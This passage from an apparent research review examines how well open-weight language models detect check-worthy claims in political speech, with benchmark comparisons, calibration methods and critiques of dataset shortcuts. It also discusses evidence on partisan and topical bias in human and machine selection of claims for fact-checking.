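Editors can argue that disagreement over what to check is useful, because if Snopes and PolitiFact had checked the same claims, together they would have covered about half as many. Lee and colleagues take the small overlap as a possible sign of a diverse field, though they also want organisations to cross-check one another's findings. Arya and colleagues see a lack of coordination that leaves claims unchecked. Both views can be right, because two newsrooms that rarely check the same claims can still neglect the same subjects. The diversity argument would be weaker if the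 outlets' choices differed along party lines.

Within a newsroom, an editor can also settle disagreements without a shared standard. *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) describes fact-checkers pitching claims to a news desk editor, who approves or rejects them after weighing, among other things, how much harm each could do. This gives the newsroom a decision that someone can defend, but it doesn't show that another editor would have made the same one. A newsroom can easily test that by giving two editors the same transcript and comparing their picks before they discuss them.

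## How well open-weight language models find check-worthy claims

A newsroom needs software that can apply its standard for check-worthiness to everything politicians say in a day. It can pay a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to assess each sentence, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. The models that are cheap to run are small, and small models do badly at this task when they get only a prompt. After training on labelled debates, some of them do very well on similar debates.

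### Why newsrooms want models they can run themselves

Volume is the main reason to use open-weight models. Full Fact's third of a million sentences a day average about four per second. Amatya, V and Setty (2026), two of whom work at Factiverse, write in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* that calling a large commercial model for every incoming claim is too slow and too expensive. Larsson, Grunnaleite and Setty (2026), in *One LLM to Train Them All*, also object to the cost of commercial models and to their closed weights. They fine-tune one small open-weight model to find claims, rank evidence and judge claims against that evidence, because keeping a separate model for each step is also expensive.

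Open-weight models save money only at high volume. Sawiński, Węcel and colleagues (2023) reported in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2023* that fine-tuning one of OpenAI's models on 7,000 examples cost about two dollars, and that renting a server for a model of similar size would have cost a few orders of magnitude more. Prices have changed since, but a server still costs the same however many sentences it processes, so a newsroom that covers two debates a month may do better to pay per sentence.

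Confidentiality matters less for a televised debate than for readers' tips or the advance text of a speech, which a newsroom may not want to send to another company. Orange's *Factiverse reliable AI fact checking in more than 100 languages* presents the option to self-host the software as a privacy feature, but this is a sales point, not a test result. *Who Argues What?* (2026), which uses small open-weight models to find arguments in American presidential debates, also cites privacy, giving law and medicine as examples of fields that need it.

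Running a model locally also keeps it from changing. Sawiński and colleagues warn that a provider can alter a model it hosts online, so the same test may give different results later. A newsroom that had chosen its cut-off by careful testing would then have to test again. Ocampo and colleagues left closed models out of their comparison because other researchers might not be able to repeat the results. A newsroom can also fine-tune a downloaded model on its own labels and keep that version for as long as it likes.

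Open-weight models, often called open-source, have parameters that anyone can download. Strictly, an open-source model also comes with its training code and information about its training data, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. Meta's Llama 2 is only open-weight, because Meta restricts some uses and has not published the training data. This matters for testing because nobody outside Meta can look up whether that data included old debate transcripts and their labels. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo 2 models, so a newsroom could check. Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 models with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters, and the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model agreed best with the human annotator. Larger models did not agree with the annotator more than smaller ones.

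### Eight fine-tuned models at CheckThat! 2024

The best-known result for open-weight models is the winning English entry in the last CheckThat! round on check-worthiness, described in *FactFinders at CheckThat! 2024* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2024). The team fine-tuned eight models, from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion parameters to Mistral AI's Mixtral with 45 billion, on 22,499 labelled sentences from ClaimBuster. They prompted the models to answer "yes" if a statement contained claims that would benefit from verification and "no" if it was opinion, trivial or impossible to verify.

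Fine-tuning normally adjusts every parameter, which takes a lot of memory. The team used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of new ones, so one graphics processor was enough. Training took four hours for Phi-3-mini, about six for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and 34 for Mixtral.

On the official test of 341 sentences, 88 of them check-worthy, the eight models' average F1 scores ranged from 0.793 to 0.820. Llama 2 7B scored highest, but retraining a model could change its score by about 0.02, so the ranking is unreliable. Mixtral scored 0.807, and Phi-3-mini scored 0.805 with a twelfth of the parameters. The version of Llama 2 that the team submitted scored 0.802, only 0.006 above the runner-up, DeBERTa, a far smaller transformer. That gap is well within the variation between training runs.

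The prompt's wording hardly affected the fine-tuned model, which had an F1 of 0.820 with the full 60-word instruction and 0.823 with an 11-word version. Removing the instruction lowered the score to 0.794. The model had evidently learned from the labelled sentences which claims are check-worthy. An editor who rewrote the instruction after fine-tuning would probably change few decisions, so fine-tuning loses much of the appeal of written criteria.

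Llama 2 7B had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.84 on this test, but its precision would fall to about 0.1 if only 1% of the sentences were check-worthy.

### Training on less than half the data

Li and colleagues also tried to shrink the training set in two steps. The first removed uninformative sentences. A sentence stayed if it was check-worthy, named a person, place or organisation, contained an "informative" verb, or had enough words left after very common ones were removed. To choose the informative verbs, the team had Mixtral sort 3,838 verbs into ten types and kept those for physical action, movement, communication, creation or destruction, and change of state. The verb test was a weak filter, because 88% of the check-worthy sentences contained such a verb and so did 77% of the others. The whole step removed about a tenth of the data.

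The second step, condensed nearest neighbour, kept every check-worthy sentence and removed some of the others. It represents sentences as points and looks for a small set that would still classify every discarded sentence correctly if each took the label of its nearest neighbour in the set. This tends to remove ordinary sentences that closely resemble one another and keep those near the boundary with check-worthy ones.

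Together the two steps left 9,907 sentences, 44% of the original data, and cut training time from 6.3 hours to 2.9. The average F1 was 0.802 with both steps and 0.820 with the full data. The second step alone scored 0.817 and the first alone 0.769, so the verb and length rules seem to have contributed little. The winning entry used the full data, so its result is not evidence for pruning.

Pruning also saves less than one might expect from the 44% figure. People had already labelled all 22,499 sentences, and the second step needs those labels to decide what to discard, so pruning doesn't reduce annotation work. It only shortens training, which takes little computing time for a model of this size.

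Label quality may matter more than quantity. Sawiński and colleagues fine-tuned the same OpenAI model twice, each time on about 7,700 ClaimBuster sentences. The F1 was 0.898 with sentences whose labels met ClaimBuster's strictest quality screen and 0.826 with sentences picked at random. A newsroom starting from nothing would probably gain more from a few thousand carefully labelled sentences than from many carelessly labelled ones.

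An open-weight model can still give different answers to the same sentence, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness. Li and colleagues nearly eliminated this randomness, ran the fine-tuned Llama 2 five times on each test sentence, and took the majority answer. All five answers agreed for 94% of the sentences. A newsroom could avoid the problem by using the model's probability of "yes" as the score.

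### A larger test in sixteen languages

American presidential debates are a narrow basis for judging models that might be used on speeches in the Polish parliament. *MultiCW* covers 123,722 texts in 16 languages, half of them check-worthy and half not, in both formal and informal writing. Besides the three criteria already described (public consequences, controversy and influence on opinion or behaviour), a claim can count as check-worthy because it comes from a public figure or institution with wide influence. Every sentence in a leaders' debate would meet this fourth criterion, so it cannot help identify which ones to check. Opinions, trivia, common knowledge and claims without consequences do not count as check-worthy.

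The researchers fine-tuned XLM-R and mDeBERTa, two multilingual transformers with fewer than 300 million parameters each, and both classified about 92% of the test texts correctly. They also gave 15 language models a prompt without examples. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-4, with 340 billion parameters, did best at 79%, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku at 75% and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 74%. The two smallest models, the versions of Llama 3.2 with one and three billion parameters, scored between 48% and 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

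These results depend heavily on the prompt. The researchers used a short prompt and a longer one that led the model through ten steps. The longer prompt raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 59% to 75% and lowered GPT-4.1's from 73% to 65%. Nemotron's 79% is the highest of thirty such results.

The researchers then tested the fine-tuned models on 27,761 texts in Italian, Macedonian, Burmese and Dutch, which they had not used in training. The table shows the share of texts each model classified correctly.

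| Model | Trained languages, formal | Trained languages, informal | New languages, formal | New languages, informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 97% | 87% | 90% | 73% |
| mDeBERTa | 97% | 88% | 90% | 83% |

Overall, XLM-R fell from 92% to 81% and mDeBERTa from 92% to 87%. The worst result, 73%, was for informal text in an unfamiliar language, which a small newsroom without its own training data would often have to handle.

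### What the fine-tuned models may have learned instead

The 97% score on formal text looks suspiciously high, given that professionals often disagree about which claims are check-worthy. The existing collections contained no formal texts labelled as not check-worthy, so the researchers took sentences from Wikipedia and gave them all that label, reasoning that an encyclopedia contains common knowledge. The check-worthy formal texts came from fact-checking work. A model could therefore score very well by learning to tell an encyclopedia from a fact-check, without learning to judge whether a claim is important.

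The informal texts have a similar problem. In 11 of the 16 languages, the collections had no informal examples of the "not check-worthy" class, so the researchers machine-translated English ones. Many of the check-worthy posts in those languages were originals, so a model could learn to recognise translated text instead of check-worthiness.

The results by language fit this suspicion. The fine-tuned models did best on Portuguese, French and German, scoring 96% to 98%, and in all three the informal "not check-worthy" texts were translations. They did worst on Arabic, where people had written both kinds of text, scoring about 80%. But prompted models, which had no training examples to learn a shortcut from, also did badly on Arabic, so the Arabic texts may be harder or have less reliable labels.

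The test on new languages has the same weakness, because the researchers also built it from Wikipedia sentences and machine translations. A better test would take both classes from one source, such as all the sentences of one speech, as the debate collections do. The 92% probably overstates how well these models would sort the sentences of a parliamentary transcript, and the 13-point gap over Nemotron probably overstates the benefit of fine-tuning.

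### Training a few thousand numbers

Prompt tuning is one way to adapt a small model without changing its parameters. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Application and Optimization of Large Models Based on Prompt Tuning*, used it on Qwen models, which are open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A language model receives a prompt as a list of numbers for each word. Prompt tuning adds extra lists in front of the prompt, which correspond to no real words, and adjusts only those until the model gives the right answers on labelled examples. For a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters, this meant training 71,680 numbers.

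The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model had an F1 of 0.42 with a written prompt and 0.53 with one labelled example added. Prompt tuning raised its F1 to 0.777, close to the 0.780 that OpenAI's GPT-4o reached with the same written prompt and no examples. With ten examples, GPT-4o reached 0.827.

The Qwen figure needs confirmation because the published accuracy of 0.886 does not match the published precision and recall, which imply an accuracy of about 0.83. The results table also gives this model and another Qwen model the same figures in four of five settings, which looks like a copying error. Prompt tuning had uneven effects, lowering the best F1 of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 0.72 to 0.66.

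In the same study, adding one labelled example to the prompt raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model, from 0.65 to 0.83. Tests that give models no examples, as *MultiCW* did, may therefore underestimate how well prompted models can perform.

### Correcting scores with similar sentences

The method in Factiverse's calibration study needs no training at all. A model first gives a sentence a score from 0 to 1. The software then finds the k most similar sentences in a collection that people have already labelled, looks at how wrong the model was about those, and shifts the new score by the average error:

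corrected score = model's score + average of (label − model's score) over the k similar sentences

The label is 1 for check-worthy and 0 otherwise, and a corrected score of 0.5 or more counts as check-worthy. Suppose the model gives the opposition leader's promise to build 100,000 homes a year a score of 0.85 because it tends to score sentences with numbers highly. The three most similar sentences in the collection are old campaign promises that the model scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. People labelled the first two as not check-worthy and the third as check-worthy. The errors, label minus score, are −0.9, −0.7 and +0.2, which average −0.47. Adding this to 0.85 gives a corrected score of 0.38, so the promise no longer counts as check-worthy.

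The formula can also be written another way:

corrected score = share of similar sentences labelled check-worthy + (model's score − its average score for the similar sentences)

In the example this is 0.33 + (0.85 − 0.80), which again gives 0.38. Most of the answer comes from the labels of old sentences, and the model only adds how much higher it rates the new sentence than its neighbours. If a model gives every sentence the same score, that difference is zero and the answer depends only on the old labels.

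Amatya and colleagues tested the method on 2,740 sentences from the 2016 presidential debates, of which 26% were check-worthy. The reference collection was 1,314 labelled sentences from 2012. A second test used 317 sentences from CheckThat! and a reference collection of 2,406. The models were Google's small open-weight Gemma 3 family, two commercial models (GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6), and a version of XLM-R that Factiverse had fine-tuned on 84,312 examples for its own product. Every model except XLM-R got a prompt with graded criteria and six examples. The table shows weighted F1 with ten similar sentences.

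| Model | 2016 debates, alone | 2016 debates, corrected | CheckThat!, alone | CheckThat!, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.855 | 0.899 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | 0.789 | 0.820 | 0.754 | 0.837 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.568 | 0.760 | 0.688 | 0.827 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.638 | 0.734 | 0.720 | 0.761 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.114 | 0.721 | 0.179 | 0.822 |

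Without correction, the tiny Gemma 3 270M (last row) did not correctly reject a single sentence. Correction raised its score on the CheckThat! sentences from 0.179 to 0.822, but using the labels of similar sentences without any model gave 0.809, so the language model contributed almost nothing to the improvement. On the debates, these labels alone gave about 0.70, so the larger Gemma 3 4B, which scored 0.760, does add something.

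Correction helped Gemma 3 4B so much partly because the model consistently flagged far too many sentences. It flagged 66% of the debate sentences when only 26% were check-worthy. It found 90% of the check-worthy sentences, but only 36% of the sentences it flagged were check-worthy. A newsroom might fix much of this by raising the cut-off for flagging a sentence or by rescaling all scores with one formula, as ClaimBuster did. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet compared their method with such simpler corrections.

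Weighted F1 also makes these results look better than they are. On the 2016 debates, a program that flagged nothing would score 0.62, higher than Gemma 3 4B without correction. Correction raised Gemma 3 4B's F1 on the check-worthy class alone from 0.52 to 0.57, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.685 without correction. According to the study's abstract, the method brings small models level with larger ones, which is nearly true for the CheckThat! sentences but not for the debates.

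### Where the correction fails

The method works by analogy, so it fails when the similar sentences are misleading. Using three similar sentences, it correctly raised Gemma 3 4B's score for "President Obama said you keep your doctor, you keep your plan" from 0.10 to 0.80. But it wrongly lowered the score for "But the Middle East still controls a lot of the prices" from 0.70 to −0.03.

The most instructive failure is "I have no loans from Russia," which annotators had labelled check-worthy. Gemma 3 4B gave it 0.30, and correction lowered that to −0.33. The drop matches the average score of 0.63 that the model had given three similar sentences, all labelled not check-worthy by people. A short denial about one's own finances is worded like the personal remarks common in debates. An editor would have seen immediately that this one mattered because a presidential candidate said it in 2016, when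 Russian interference was a campaign issue, but a collection of sentences from 2012 lacks that context.

Corrected scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, as in these examples, so they are no longer probabilities. They could still be used to rank sentences, but the study measures only yes-or-no decisions and does not show whether the best candidates would rank highest.

The study also gives each corrected score a 95% confidence interval, which should tell an editor how far to trust it. The interval depends on how much the errors on the similar sentences vary:

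corrected score ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the errors) / √k

For the housing promise, this gives a range from about −0.3 to 1.0, which is too wide to rule anything out. In the tests, however, the intervals were too narrow. With three similar sentences, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value for 65% of the debate sentences and 54% of the check-worthy ones. With ten similar sentences, coverage fell to 47% and 33%, respectively.

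The formula probably explains why more evidence made things worse. Dividing by √k gives the uncertainty about the average error, which shrinks as k grows, but the uncertainty about a single sentence does not shrink because its label is still either 0 or 1. Amatya and colleagues advise using the intervals only as a rough guide to which scores are less certain than others. A newsroom that used them to choose sentences for human review would miss many that needed it.

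The method is still attractive in practice because editors can update it without retraining. If they change their minds about forecasts, they can relabel the forecasts in the reference collection and the next speech will get different scores. The researchers plan to study this but have not done so. They found that performance levelled off at about 1,500 to 2,000 reference sentences, a manageable number to label, when they used three or five similar ones.

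### Why two studies from 2026 disagree

In *MultiCW*, fine-tuned models beat every prompted model by at least 13 points. In Factiverse's tests, prompted GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the company's fine-tuned model on both datasets. *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale* (Amatya and Setty, 2026) had compared the same fine-tuned approach with large models on the company's production data. The calibration study cites that work as part of the evidence that prompted models do worse, although its own results suggest the opposite.

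The tests differ in ways that favour either fine-tuned or prompted models. *MultiCW* prompted models from 2024 and 2025 without examples, while Factiverse gave newer models six examples. *MultiCW* covered 16 languages, and *Multilingual and Multi-topical Benchmark of Fine-tuned Language models and Large Language Models* (2023) found that prompted models generally do better in English. That older comparison put fine-tuned models only slightly ahead, so the gap of 13 points is not typical. *MultiCW* also tested its fine-tuned models on texts from the same sources as their training data, so they may have benefited from the shortcuts described above.

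How well a model was fine-tuned probably makes the most difference. Five studies used almost the same 318 sentences, 108 of them check-worthy, which served as the CheckThat! test set in 2023 and as a practice set in 2024. (Factiverse's version has one sentence fewer.) *IAI Group at CheckThat! 2024* (Aarnes, Setty and Galuščáková, 2024) and Li and colleagues' study also report results on the official 2024 test, which has new sentences. The table gives F1 for the check-worthy class.

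| System | Study | Practice set | Official 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, fine-tuned | Li and colleagues | 0.932 | 0.805 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | Li and colleagues | 0.917 | 0.820 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Aarnes and colleagues | 0.902 | 0.753 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | Sawiński and colleagues | 0.894 | |
| GPT-4o, ten examples | Yu and colleagues | 0.827 | |
| Qwen2 1.5B, prompt tuning | Yu and colleagues | 0.777 | |
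| Claude Opus 4.6, six examples | Amatya and colleagues | 0.761 | |
| GPT-5.2, six examples | Amatya and colleagues | 0.731 | |
| GPT-4, a few examples | Aarnes and colleagues | 0.667 | 0.658 |
| Gemma 3 4B, six examples | Amatya and colleagues | 0.655 | |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned by Factiverse | Amatya and colleagues | 0.547 | |
| Mistral 7B, a few examples | Aarnes and colleagues | 0.491 | 0.503 |

Factiverse's fine-tuned model scored 0.547 on sentences where other teams' fine-tuned models reached about 0.9. The company had trained it for many languages and partly on its own annotations, which may define check-worthiness differently from ClaimBuster's labellers. So the calibration study shows that good prompted models beat one particular fine-tuned model, which was weak on this test. Models that other teams fine-tuned for English debates easily beat both commercial models. One of these was a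 DeBERTa model that Sawiński and colleagues trained in under an hour on graphics cards with 11 gigabytes of memory each.

The last column weakens the case for fine-tuning a little. Between the practice set and the official test, RoBERTa's score fell by 0.15 and Phi-3-mini's by 0.13, while prompted GPT-4 and Mistral 7B scored about the same on both. A harder test should have lowered the prompted models' scores too, so the fine-tuned models more likely learned patterns in the older labels that did not carry over. However, two multilingual models that Aarnes and colleagues fine-tuned showed no such drop. RoBERTa and the Llama and Phi models still scored well above GPT-4 on the official test.

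A newsroom should probably fine-tune a small open-weight model if a good labelled collection resembles its material. If no such collection exists, or if it doesn't cover the newsroom's language or kind of text, there is much less reason to expect the small model to perform best.

### Newer models

Newer open-weight models may score higher than these. The strongest fine-tuned results come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and Gemma 4 has since succeeded Gemma 3, the newest open-weight family in the calibration study. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) tested Gemma 4 models with up to 31 billion parameters, but on verifying biomedical claims, not on choosing which claims to verify. *Who Argues What?*, from September 2026, deals with American debates but uses Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models from 2024. No published check-worthiness test appears to cover the open-weight models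 released in the second half of 2026.

Newer models will probably do much better than Gemma 3 when given only a prompt, since the prompted scores have the most room to rise. The fine-tuned scores may rise less, because Phi-3-mini already reached 0.932 on the practice set and some of the remaining errors on any of these tests must come from labels on which people would disagree.

Newsrooms can run the missing test themselves. They would need fresh speeches, because a model released in late 2026 may have seen the old debates and their labels in training. Most of the work would be labelling. If 1% of sentences are check-worthy, somebody has to read about 10,000 sentences to find 100 good examples. Labelling only the sentences that the software ranks highly would be much quicker, but it would leave out the check-worthy claims the software missed.

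## Whether machine selection changes which politicians and topics are checked

People wrote the criteria or the labels for any model a newsroom uses, and many of the labels record which claims fact-checkers chose to check. If those claims differed systematically from the ones fact-checkers could have chosen, the model can learn this selection bias. Fact-checkers' past choices are therefore the baseline for judging what machine selection adds.

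### Who gets checked without machines

American conservatives often accuse fact-checkers of singling out Republicans. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans*, counted PolitiFact's checks of every member of Congress from 2018 to 2021, including members it never checked. Much of the earlier work covered only politicians who had been checked at least once. PolitiFact made about 0.38 checks per member per year, or roughly 820 in all. A fifth of the members received 90% of them, and most members received none. Bernie Sanders was checked more often than all the members from 22 states combined.

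Greene and colleagues then controlled for leadership posts, press mentions, years in Congress, Facebook activity and the quality of what members shared online. Republicans received 0.03 more checks a year than Democrats, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.16. Leaders received about two more a year than other members. The interval excludes a party gap as large as the leadership gap but not a moderate one, since 0.16 is about 40% of the average member's total. The study leaves out Donald Trump, who was president for most of the period and never sat in Congress. The collection that Markowitz and colleagues used contains 513 PolitiFact checks of Trump.

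The focus on famous politicians also makes coverage uneven across states. Vermont, West Virginia and Wisconsin have 2.5% of the American population, but their members received 23% of the checks. Members from Arkansas, Nebraska, South Dakota and Wyoming received none. Greene and colleagues warn that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may handle obscure politicians' claims badly if those politicians make different kinds of claims.

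### Why one record supports opposite conclusions

*Why Us and not Them?* (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2025) reports that PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats between January 2009 and January 2013. PolitiFact rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones half true or worse.

Andreottola and Louis-Sidois built a game-theory model in which a fact-checker wants only to catch falsehoods, whoever says them. It would shift its checks towards the party that misleads more, and politicians in that party, who lose votes and reputation when caught, would become more careful. The shift would stop only when a check on either party was equally likely to uncover a falsehood, so an impartial fact-checker should find falsehoods in the same share of its checks on each party. PolitiFact's shares were unequal, and Andreottola and Louis-Sidois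 conclude that it was not impartial in this sense.

However, the record fits two opposite biases. The fact-checker could be strongly biased towards Democrats, liking to confirm their true statements and expose Republicans' false ones. Or it could be mildly biased towards Republicans and gain more from catching Democrats, which would make Democrats more careful and lower their share of falsehoods. This second explanation also requires that Republicans more often lack a true fact to cite and that politicians suffer little from being caught.

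The conclusion depends on the assumptions that politicians adjust to scrutiny and that fact-checkers look only for false claims. PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, has said that the site chooses claims by news judgment and aims to balance its checks across the parties. A newsroom that checked fewer claims from the more misleading party to stay balanced would find unequal shares of false claims between the parties, even if it favored neither.

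Published fact-checks alone can't show whether selection is biased, because nobody knows how often each party misleads. Suppose two parties each make 1,000 checkable claims, of which 300 from party A and 200 from party B are false. A fact-checker with no party preference checks one in ten of the false claims and, because some true claims also look doubtful, one in fifty of the true ones. Party A gets 44 checks, 68% of them on false claims, and party B gets 36, 56% of them on false claims. If each party had instead made 250 false claims, the same published record would mean that the fact-checker had caught 12% of party A's false claims and only 8% of party B's, which would be a clear bias.

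Comparing fact-checkers with one another avoids part of this problem, because they all choose from the same politicians. Louis-Sidois's *Both Judge and Party?* compares the six main general-interest fact-checkers in France, each attached to a news outlet, up to July 2021. They were less likely to check politicians and groups close to their outlet's politics, and when they did, they were more likely to pick statements they judged correct. Fact-checkers with links to the government checked the ruling party less often, and the differences grew before elections. American data gave similar results. Differences in honesty between parties cannot explain why two outlets treat the same party differently, so this is the strongest evidence here that political leaning affects selection. It does not show which outlet, if any, is neutral.

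The Spanish study *Can we detect bias in political fact-checking?* (2023) examined the verdicts of the fact-checker Newtral. Its statistical model would indicate bias only if all parties were equally accurate and the fact-checkers applied their method systematically. Interviews at Newtral showed that they applied it loosely, so the researchers attributed the pattern in the verdicts to journalistic decisions. Training a model on such decisions would turn them into something like a fixed rule.

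Results also depend on whether researchers count the speakers or the people mentioned. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, by Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, analysed 35,014 statements that Snopes and PolitiFact checked between 2008 and 2023. The false ones were 88.1% more likely than the true ones to mention Democrats and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans. These figures need not contradict PolitiFact's earlier record, which concerns speakers. False statements that mentioned politicians also tended to be pro-Republican, so many were probably attacks on Democrats.

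### What ClaimBuster's scores added

ClaimBuster's trial in the 2016 primaries provides the most direct evidence on machine scoring. Hassan and colleagues counted 776 Republican sentences and 484 Democratic ones with scores above 0.5. Republicans had 62% of the high scores, but they also held more debates and spoke about two thirds of the sentences. Only 5.06% of Republican sentences scored above 0.5, compared with 6.73% of Democratic ones. A Democratic sentence was therefore a third more likely to get a high score, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

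ClaimBuster gave Trump's debate sentences fewer high scores, and more scores of 0.3 or below, than those of Ted Cruz, Hillary Clinton or Bernie Sanders. PolitiFact's staff, however, checked Trump the most. PolitiFact (2016) reported 158 checks of Trump up to 29 June, out of 650 in 16 months, and explained that he had been more available on television early in the campaign and had taken part in more debates than Clinton or Sanders. The two measures differ, since PolitiFact covered the whole campaign and ClaimBuster scored single sentences in debates. Trump may have made fewer checkable claims per sentence. But an editor choosing claims by score would have seen fewer of Trump's claims per hundred sentences than of the other three candidates'.

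Most topics made up similar shares of ClaimBuster's high-scoring sentences and of the claims checked by CNN and PolitiFact. The economy made up about half of both, international affairs about 14%, immigration about 10% and crime 4%. Social issues, which include abortion, made up about 9% of the claims checked by CNN and PolitiFact and about 2% of ClaimBuster's high-scoring sentences. Sanders talked about social issues more than the other leading candidates did, so choosing fewer claims on that topic can also reduce his share of the checks.

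These topic shares are rough because a program assigned the topics by counting keywords. In the two debates that the team also sorted by hand, the program assigned no topic to 26 of the 83 sentences that had one, and the wrong topic to six others.

A list without a tight limit can avoid some of these losses. *LiveFC* (2024) describes a system that identified all 30 claims PolitiFact had checked from the first 2024 presidential debate, along with others that PolitiFact had not. But a long list makes full coverage easier, and the result doesn't show which claims would have made the list if an editor had time for only ten.

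### Vague, implied and moral claims

Higher scores for sentences with numbers may explain part of the gap on social issues. In ClaimBuster's training data, sentences with a number were more likely to be check-worthy than non-factual, while those without one were nearly five times as likely to be non-factual as check-worthy. The model also uses thousands of other features, so removing a number would not always lower a sentence's score as much as these ratios suggest, but it would usually help the speaker avoid attention.

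A system that has learned to look for statistics might give a low rank to statements that a reporter could investigate. Instead of "One police station in three has closed since 2015", an opposition leader could say "You can't find a policeman in this town any more", which gives the same impression without a figure or a date. "Ask yourselves who paid for the minister's holiday" accuses somebody of corruption but is phrased as an instruction. "They have abandoned our veterans" sounds like a moral judgment, though listeners will probably take it as a claim about spending.

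A speaker who knew that figures raise a sentence's score could keep an accusation and drop the figure. Because ClaimBuster scores each sentence separately, the speaker could also split the claim across two sentences so that neither contains all of it. Another option is to add accurate statistics to crowd out other claims. If an editor reads the top fifty claims and thirty of them are correct figures about bus routes and school meals, only twenty places remain for everything else.

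The way the scores work suggests that politicians could avoid being checked by making vague claims, though Hassan and colleagues did not observe this tactic. Politicians already have reasons to be vague, since human fact-checkers find it harder to rate a claim with no date or quantity. Machine selection adds an earlier stage at which vagueness helps, because the claim may never reach a person who would recognise the insinuation. A newsroom could use written criteria to instruct a language model to include implied accusations, but it would have to test whether the model detected them equally well from every party.

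### Whose language and whose harms

Detection may also be less accurate for some speakers' languages, as it was for Arabic in *MultiCW*. Such a gap matters more when check-worthy claims are rare. If 1% of sentences are check-worthy and a model makes errors at the same rate on both classes, about one in four flagged sentences would be check-worthy at 97% accuracy, roughly the level for French. At 80%, the level for Arabic, only one in 26 would be. An editor who spent the same time reading flagged sentences in each language would find far fewer check-worthy claims made to Arabic-speaking voters.

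Software can also favour the concerns of a large group over those of a small one. Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, simulated the spread of true and false claims through a real network of Twitter followers. The network had a small group of experts and two communities, a majority and a minority, which prioritised different topics. A model scored claims by predicted check-worthiness multiplied by predicted spread, and simulated fact-checkers then removed any false claims they checked. The researchers measured how much this improved each community's beliefs on the topics that mattered to it.

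Training the model on the most widely shared claims benefited the majority 1.33 times as much as the minority. Taking equal numbers of popular claims from each community was meant to be fairer, but it raised the ratio to 1.86. The minority's benefit rose from 0.018 to 0.022 on the study's scale, while the majority's rose from 0.024 to 0.041, so balancing the training data does not necessarily balance the results. Of the three labelling methods, having people from a knowledgeable community label the claims gave the largest total benefit and the smallest gap, with a ratio of 1.5. Neumann and Wolczynski say that such a simulation can help to rank the options but not to predict real effects.

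A newsroom might instead ask a language model to judge harm from a particular group's point of view. In *Diverse, but Divisive*, Neumann, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, on 160 fact-checked claims, and compared its answers with 1,592 ratings from 27 American workers. The ratings measured how likely a claim was to harm some demographic groups more than others. When prompted to answer as a man or as a woman, the model exaggerated the differences between men's and women's ratings, even on health and science, where the workers' ratings differed little. It also rated claims about American politics as more harmful than the workers did, possibly because it counted political parties as groups that could be harmed.

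When the prompt did not mention gender, the model's ratings were about equally close to men's and women's on most topics. The clearest exception was abortion, where the average squared difference was 0.86 from men's ratings and 2.16 from women's with one prompt, and 0.57 and 1.69 with another. The size of this gap is uncertain because only 19 claims were about abortion and women supplied 61 of the ratings. The test still gives newsrooms a reason to ask the people concerned instead of telling a model to imitate them, because the model may invent disagreements they do not have.

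### When published checks become training data

Some models, such as the one in *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates*, learn from published fact-checks. If editors choose claims from a model's list and developers later retrain the model on those choices, its training data will partly reflect its own earlier selections.

Suppose that 9% of a newsroom's checks concern social issues and that a model trained on them gives the topic only 2% of the places on its list, the same shortfall as in the ClaimBuster comparison. Developers retrain the model each year on that year's checks, and the shortfall stays proportional. If editors find a share *h* of their claims without the list, and 9% of those still concern social issues, then

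next year's share = h × 9% + (1 − h) × 2/9 × this year's share

If editors rely entirely on the list (*h* = 0), the topic's share falls from 9% to 2%, then 0.4%, then 0.1%. If they find half their claims elsewhere, it falls to 5.5% and settles at about 5.1%. In this example, independent monitoring keeps the topic from vanishing but does not remove the bias. A newsroom could also slow the decline by keeping older checks in the training data.

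None of these studies followed a newsroom through several rounds of retraining, so the size of the effect is unknown. Political speech may be especially prone to it, because Wright found its check-worthiness labels much more subjective than those for rumours or for missing Wikipedia citations. Associations between topics and politicians also change with the government. An earlier version of Chuai and colleagues' study, *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023), found that checked statements about jobs and trade named politicians more often under Barack Obama, while those about criminal justice and race did so more often under Trump. Most topics showed no significant difference, but for the rest, a model trained under one president could keep applying the old associations under the next.

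### Changing only the speaker's name

If a language model reads the speaker's name, it might score the same words differently for different politicians. A newsroom could test this by scoring every sentence of a debate, rescoring them with the speakers' names or parties swapped, and counting how many enter or leave the top fifty. No published study appears to have done this for check-worthiness. Majer and Šnajder gave models the real speaker and party but did not swap them. The added information hardly changed GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy.

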